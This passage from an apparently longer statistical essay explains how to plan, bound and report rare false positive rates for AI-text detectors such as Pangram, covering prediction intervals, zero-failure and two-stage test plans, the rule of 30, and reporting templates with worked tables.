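Random-effects models give two different intervals. The confidence interval for the average shows how precisely the tests measure the average rate over all kinds of text. It shrinks towards zero width as testers add corpora. The prediction interval shows where the true rate for one new corpus is likely to lie. It can't become narrower than the actual differences between corpora. On the log-odds scale, a common formula for it is

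*μ̂* ± *t* · √(*τ̂*² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of *μ̂* and *t* is a multiplier of about 2, or more if there are few corpora.

If *τ* were 1.7 and *μ* were known exactly, 5% of corpora would have an error rate more than 16 times the median, or about four times the average.

The formula treats the estimate of *τ* as the true value, although a handful of studies can't measure *τ* well. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) shows in simulations that intervals that ignore this uncertainty are usually too narrow. Its method accounts for the uncertainty, and the resulting 95% intervals typically reached 95% coverage with more than three studies. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) accounts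 for the uncertainty by drawing many plausible values of *τ* and simulating a new study for each. These intervals covered the true value at least as often as existing ones and were generally only a little wider. Both methods need an estimate and a variance for each study, so neither solves the problem of clean tests.

The right interval depends on the texts an institution checks. A company that screens many kinds of writing, in roughly the mix that the corpora represent, can use the interval for the average error rate to predict its total number of false flags. A chemistry department that wants to check lab reports needs the prediction interval if nobody has tested the detector on lab reports. If someone has, that result is more relevant than either interval.

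### The five Pangram tests under three assumptions

A binomial-normal model fitted to the five Pangram tests in the usual way estimates *τ* as zero, because both errors are in the largest corpus, where a single error rate would make them most likely. The model therefore returns the summed rate of 0.0062%, and its output looks like evidence that the corpora's error rates don't differ.

A Bayesian beta-binomial model shows how weak this evidence is. It assumes that the five corpora are random draws from the kinds of text of interest, that texts within a corpus are independent, and that the detector version and the definition of a flag were the same throughout. The last assumption is false, so the figures again only illustrate the method. The prior gives equal probability to every order of magnitude for the average rate, up to a limit of 1%. The table gives the results for three fixed amounts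 of variation between corpora.

| Standard deviation of the true rates | Average rate (median estimate) | 95% upper bound for the average | 95% upper bound for a new corpus | Chance that a new corpus has a rate above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.005% | 0.015% | 0.015% | Almost 0 |
| Equal to the average | 0.005% | 0.026% | 0.031% | 0.5% |
| Three times the average | 0.006% | 0.25% | 0.12% | 6% |

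The best guess for the average hardly changes from the first row to the last, but its upper bound rises 17-fold. The first row's bound is slightly below the exact bound of 0.0195% for the summed counts because this prior favours low rates.

In the last row, the bound for a new corpus is lower than the bound for the average because the error rate varies so much between corpora. Most corpora have a rate close to zero, and a few bad ones produce nearly all the errors. Those few raise the average, but a 95% bound for a new corpus can leave out the worst 5% of corpora. The last column is therefore also useful to someone worried about a rare bad genre.

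The data barely distinguish between the rows. If the three amounts of variation were equally plausible before the tests, their probabilities afterwards would be 37%, 36% and 27%. Averaging the rows with these weights gives a 1.7% chance that a new corpus has a rate above 0.1%. Emi's list supports the last row, since a *τ* of 1.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of about four times the average.

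In the last row, the upper bound for the average error rate also depends on the highest average the prior allows. Raising that limit from 1% to 10% doubles the bound to about 0.5%, but barely changes it in the other two rows. When error rates vary strongly between corpora, five corpora are too few to rule out a high average, and only tests on more kinds of text can do that.

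## How to plan and report a test of a rare error

Many of the problems described so far are hard to fix after a test, but testers can avoid most of them by making a few decisions before they run the detector, starting with the highest false positive rate they would accept.

### Choosing the rate first

A university can work out its highest acceptable rate from the number of false flags it could handle. If it checks 100,000 human-written papers a year and its staff could investigate 100 false flags fairly, the rate is 0.1%. A test for that rate needs 2,995 texts if it must produce no false positives.

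*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper about software that reads bank statements and invoices, has the person responsible for the work, not the software's developer, set the limit on the rate of critical errors. The software may process documents automatically only if the upper bound on that rate is no higher than the limit.

A lower limit isn't always worth the extra testing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a search for flaws in tests of AI models, says that ruling out very low rates takes extremely large samples, but that such rates are probably acceptable for its purpose. False accusations do more harm, so a university should set a lower limit, but a limit of 1 in a million would take about 3 million clean texts. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009)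 advises testers with such strict requirements to look for another method of verification. A university could, for example, require evidence from drafts before it acts on any flag.

The test must be larger if the limit has to hold for several kinds of text at once. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a paper on programs that preselect items from large collections, uses the Bonferroni correction. With six kinds of text and a limit of 0.1%, the correction requires 4,786 clean texts of each kind, or 28,716 in total. With 2,995 of each, every bound would be valid on its own, but the chance that at least one of the six bounds is too low could reach 26%.

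### Allowing a few errors

A detector with a true error rate well below the limit can still make an error in a long test. The table shows four test plans for a limit of 0.1%. Under each plan, a detector with a true rate of 0.1% would pass at most 5% of the time. The last three columns show how often a detector with a lower true rate would fail.

| Errors allowed | Texts | Fails at a true rate of 0.05% | Fails at 0.02% | Fails at 0.01% |
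|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 78% | 45% | 26% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 69% | 25% | 8% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 61% | 13% | 3% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 54% | 7% | 1% |

A detector whose error rate is a tenth of the limit still has about a one in four chance of failing the clean test. Allowing two errors reduces that chance to 3% but takes about twice as many texts. For a detector with half the permitted error rate to pass about 80% of the time, the test needs roughly 19,400 texts and has to allow 12 errors.

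A plan has to state its confidence level, because the number of trials needed depends on it. In Gilliam and colleagues' guide for contraband detection equipment, where the same formulas apply, 23 clean trials are enough to show at 68% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%. At 95% confidence it takes 59. Not every field uses 95%, and the standards body ASTM lists 99%, 95%, 90% and 63.2% as common levels for reliability tests. At 63.2%, the rule of three becomes a "rule of one", and a clean test on 200 texts gives an upper bound of 0.5%, instead of 1.5% at 95%.

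Engineers also use a "three times rule", which is easy to confuse with the rule of three. STAT COE (2013), a US centre for test statistics, describes a test that runs for three times the required average time between failures and allows one failure, which gives 80% confidence. For a detector with an error limit of 0.1%, this corresponds to 3,000 texts with one error allowed. Reaching 95% confidence with one error allowed takes 4,742 texts.

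Some researchers prefer to allow no errors. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, studied age-estimation software for shops' self-checkout tills. They set the threshold just high enough that the software mistakes no minor in the test for an adult, then measure how many adults it stops unnecessarily. In a simulation with 600 minors, one outlier pushed the threshold to 26.9 years, and the software stopped 29% of adults. With a different sample of 1,500 minors, the threshold was 25.1 years and the software stopped 23% of adults.

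Ivrissimtzis and colleagues accept this sensitivity because allowing a few errors would be ambiguous. It could reflect a deliberate compromise between false positives and false negatives, or it could excuse poor test images. They prefer a carefully checked test set and note that their tests are easy to repeat. The case for allowing errors is stronger for AI-text detectors, because even a carefully checked corpus may contain a few wrong labels, and a plan that allows no errors would fail a good detector for correctly flagging a mislabeled text.

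### Bounding a rate or estimating it

A clean test can show that an error rate is low enough, but it can't measure the rate. To measure it, biometric testers, who study how often fingerprint or face recognition fails, use a "rule of 30". According to *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one.

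The number comes from the binomial model. When errors are rare, the standard error of a count of *k* errors is about √*k*, or 1/√*k* as a share of the count. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so the condition is

1.645/√*k* = 0.3,

which gives *k* = 30. Other levels of precision need the following numbers:

| Precision at 90% confidence | Errors needed | Texts at a true rate of 0.1% | Texts at a true rate of 0.01% |
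|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50% | 11 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Within 30% | 30 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Within 20% | 73 | 73,000 | 730,000 |
| Within 10% | 276 | 276,000 | 2,760,000 |

The last two rows use figures from Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a presentation at the US standards institute NIST. Mansfield and Wayman give 260 as the number of errors needed for 10% precision.

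Estimating a rate of 0.01% to within 30% takes ten times as many texts as showing with a clean test that the rate is below 0.01%. The smaller test is enough for a university that only needs to know whether a detector meets its limit, but a researcher who wants to subtract false positives from a measured share of AI writing needs an estimate. Pangram 4's 41 errors in a million web texts satisfy the rule of 30 and give the rate to within about 26%, while the 2 errors in 20,100 old web pages are too few to satisfy it.

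*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes software for evaluating speaker recognition, reports that the rule works well in practice if there are at least 30 errors of each kind. Mansfield and Wayman are more cautious, because the rule assumes independent trials. They advise testers to recruit as many people as they can before collecting several attempts from each. They also warn that once a test is large enough, bias in the choice of volunteers matters more than chance. The same is true of detector tests, where testing another 300,000 web pages would show almost nothing about the error rate on poems.

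### Deciding in advance when to stop

To apply the rule of 30, it is better to divide 30 by the expected error rate and test that many cases, however many errors occur. Iyer warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because the tester then can't know in advance how large the test will be.

A more harmful mistake is to extend a test because its first result was disappointing. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 texts, finds one error, and adds 1,747 more to reach the 4,742 needed for a test that allows one error. Under either plan alone, a detector with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass only 5% of the time. If the tester starts with the first plan and switches to the second after an error, that detector passes 7.6% of the time. Allowing two further extensions, for a second and a third error, raises this to about 11%.

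The tester can allow for an extension by planning it. For a limit of 0.1%, one such plan starts with 3,688 texts:

- If there are no errors, the detector passes.
- If there is one error, the tester adds 1,312 texts, and the detector passes if those are clean.
- If there are two or more errors, the detector fails.

This plan also passes a detector whose true rate equals the limit only 5% of the time. A detector with a true rate of 0.01% passes 92% of the time, the same as in a fixed test of 4,742 texts with one permitted error, but the two-stage test needs only about 4,000 texts on average.

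Inspectors of data quality already use such plans. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) compares one-stage and two-stage checks of labels that people have assigned to data. In one of its two-stage plans, the inspector knows the batch sizes and error limits before checking any labels. The first batch has 298 items and passes with up to 4 errors. If the result is unclear, the inspector checks a second batch of 298 items, and the limit is 11 errors across both batches.

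Starting a new test after an error is worse than extending the current one. If a developer tests a detector with a false positive rate of 1% on five different sets of 200 human texts, the chance of at least one clean run is 51%. Publishing only a clean run hides the errors in the others. The developer should report the results for all 1,000 texts.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that if developers have to name their threshold before the test, there must be a clear rule for what happens when they fail. For a detector, the rule could let developers try again with a new version on new texts, provided they also publish the failed test. Kaur recommends publicly registering the target rates, the sampling method and the decision criteria in advance, as medical researchers do for drug trials. Outsiders can then check whether a published result comes from the test that the tester planned.

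### What a reader needs to know

A clear report gives readers enough information to calculate the bound themselves and to judge which texts it covers. The table lists this information for the test of Pangram 4 on old web pages.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Errors and cases, as whole numbers | 2 errors in 20,100 |
| Unit counted | One web page, up to 750 words |
| Detector version | Pangram 4 |
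| Threshold, and how the tester set it | The detector's own verdicts, with "mixed" counted as a flag |
| Source and date of the texts | 670 random pages from each of 30 Common Crawl collections, all from before 2022 |
| Bound, with confidence level and sidedness | 0.031%, one-sided 95% |
| Results by subgroup | Errors for each of the 30 collections; 670 clean pages give a bound of 0.45% |
| Exclusions | Pages with fewer than 500 characters |

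For a pooled result, readers also need the counts from each study, the model used to combine them and a prediction interval for a new kind of text. Without the counts, they can't check whether a continuity correction or one very large corpus produced the pooled rate.

The unit matters because the same test can be counted in more than one. Kaur gives an example from the model card of Claude 2, an AI model from Anthropic. The card reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact two-sided interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, although answers are what users receive.

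Reporting the result as a count, such as "0 of 200", also avoids false precision. In a test on 200 texts, each error changes the rate by 0.5 percentage points, so "0.00%" is more precise than the test allows. One decimal place in a percentage makes sense from about 1,000 cases and two from about 10,000.

Readers can't calculate an upper bound on the error rate from a rounded "0.0%" without a denominator. It could mean no errors in 50 texts, which gives an upper bound of 5.8%, or 499 errors in a million texts. In the 2020 admissions essays, Pangram's "AI" verdicts came to 0.0% of essays but 0.2% of applicants, so the 0.0% must have included at least one flagged essay.

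Software can provide the missing range automatically. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a collection meet a criterion. If it finds none in a sample of *n* records, it reports an estimate of zero and an upper end of 2.3/*n* or 1%, whichever is higher, where 2.3 is the numerator for 90% confidence. It gives no estimate from fewer than 100 records unless those are the whole collection.

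Exclusions can change the denominator without the reader noticing. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* recommends publishing the number of cases at each stage, from planning to scoring, and the rules for excluding the rest. In its own experiment, 20 of 24 components had enough data for a reference measurement, so its result of 0 false signals in 20 covers only those components. The upper limit on their false-signal rate was 13.9%, against a tolerance of 20%.

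That experiment also contains 3,456,000 simulated runs, but the paper uses the number of components as the denominator because runs of the same component aren't independent. Counting each component separately under each of three demand conditions gives 0 errors in 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats this as a description and bases its verdict on the 13.9% limit. It also states that a limit below 20% does not guarantee a false alarm rate of 5%.

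### Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields for red-team tests in which no harmful answers appeared. Several of the fields apply directly to detectors:

- the unit of a trial, with the exact number of trials and errors in that unit
- how strongly errors within a group are related, or an upper limit for this
- an exact upper bound calculated from the actual counts, and a second bound that allows for groups
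- the smallest difference that the tester designed the test to detect, chosen in advance
- how far the test cases differ from the ones in real use
- the strongest claim that the test supports

Kaur asks for two bounds because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. Her second bound comes from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. Other reporting fields, such as the success rate of new kinds of attack, are specific to red-teaming.

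In the last field, the developer should say whether the true rate might be too low for any feasible test to confirm and, if so, name the other evidence they rely on. Most of the form requires no new measurements, but developers rarely publish even the basics. In nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful answers and trials.

### Supported, refuted or unresolved

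Many reports give only a pass or a fail, with no verdict for a test that was too small to settle the question. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to use an AI system, labels each claim supported, refuted or unresolved, with a fourth label for claims that don't apply. The tester sets the highest acceptable rate before the test. The claim is supported only if the upper bound is at or below that rate. If the upper bound is higher, the claim remains unresolved, which Srivastava stresses does not mean safe. For an error rate, a natural criterion for "refuted" is that the lower bound is also above the acceptable rate.

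The table applies these verdicts to four earlier tests, with limits chosen for illustration.

| Test | Highest acceptable rate | What the data show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 0 errors in 1,992 texts | 0.5% | Upper bound 0.15% | Supported |
| Pangram, 0 errors in 200 texts | 1% | Upper bound 1.49% | Unresolved |
| Pangram 4, 2 errors in 20,100 pages | 0.01% | Upper bound 0.031% | Unresolved |
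| Originality.ai, 19 errors in 495 passages | 0.5% | Interval starts at 2.3% | Refuted |

In R-BED, a supported claim also has an expiry date and covers only the version and conditions tested. After a major change to a component that the evidence critically depends on, the claim becomes unresolved again until someone repeats the test. This would affect detectors often, since tests published in 2026 cover at least five versions of Pangram. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether the framework leads to better decisions, but its rule for rates is sound because it is the ordinary upper bound with a limit fixed in advance.

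### Three sentences rewritten

The first sentence below uses Allaham and Diakopoulos's wording about their 200 human-written texts. The other two are typical of advertisements and reviews.

| Original | What the data support |
|---|---|
| The detectors had a "zero false positive rate". | Neither detector flagged any of 200 human-written texts from the RAID benchmark, all from before ChatGPT. The upper bound on each detector's false positive rate for such texts is 1.5% (one-sided, 95%). For each of the four kinds of text, with 50 examples, it is 5.8%. |
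| Independent tests confirm a false positive rate of 0.01%. | With the threshold set as close to 0.01% as the test allowed, the detector flagged 1 of 1,992 human-written texts. The upper bound is 0.24% (one-sided, 95%), so the test can't confirm a rate of 0.01%. |
| Across five studies, the pooled false positive rate is 0.006%. | Different versions of Pangram made 2 errors in 32,285 texts (0/200, 0/306, 0/1,992, 0/9,687 and 2/20,100). If one rate applies to all of them, its upper bound is 0.02%. If rates vary strongly between kinds of text, a new kind has about a 6% chance of a rate above 0.1%. |

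The new versions are longer, mostly because they add counts and conditions that the writer already knows. If space is short, "0 of 200 (upper bound 1.5%)" is enough to prevent the worst misunderstanding, that the false positive rate is zero.

### Good detectors with small tests

Developers of new detectors may reasonably find it unfair to rank detectors by their upper bounds, because the ranking partly reflects testing budgets. A new detector with no false positives on 200 texts has a bound 150 times as high as an established one with none on 30,000, even if both are equally good.

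Dropping the bound would hide the problem, since a detector with a true false positive rate of 1% can also pass a small test. It is fairer to report the bound with an estimate and the detector's earlier record. In the table, three detectors each passed the same 200-text test. The estimate starts from a uniform prior and counts each text in the earlier record as a tenth of a text.

| Earlier record | New test | Upper bound from the new test alone | Estimate with the earlier record |
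|---|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in about 14,000 texts | 0 of 200 | 1.49% | 0.075% |
| None | 0 of 200 | 1.49% | 0.50% |
| 19 errors in 495 texts | 0 of 200 | 1.49% | 1.2% |

The bound is the same for all three, but the estimates differ by a factor of 15. The first detector's good record lowers its estimate, and the second is not treated as if it had a bad record. The report should state the weight of a tenth and show the counts behind the record.

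A developer who dislikes the bound can also lower it by testing more texts. Old human-written texts are plentiful, and running a detector on 3,000 of them takes little work, whereas surgeons can't add a thousand patients to a series just to get a better upper limit. Until the developer runs that larger test, a university can use the estimate to decide which detector to test further, but it should use the bound to decide whether to act on a flag against a student.
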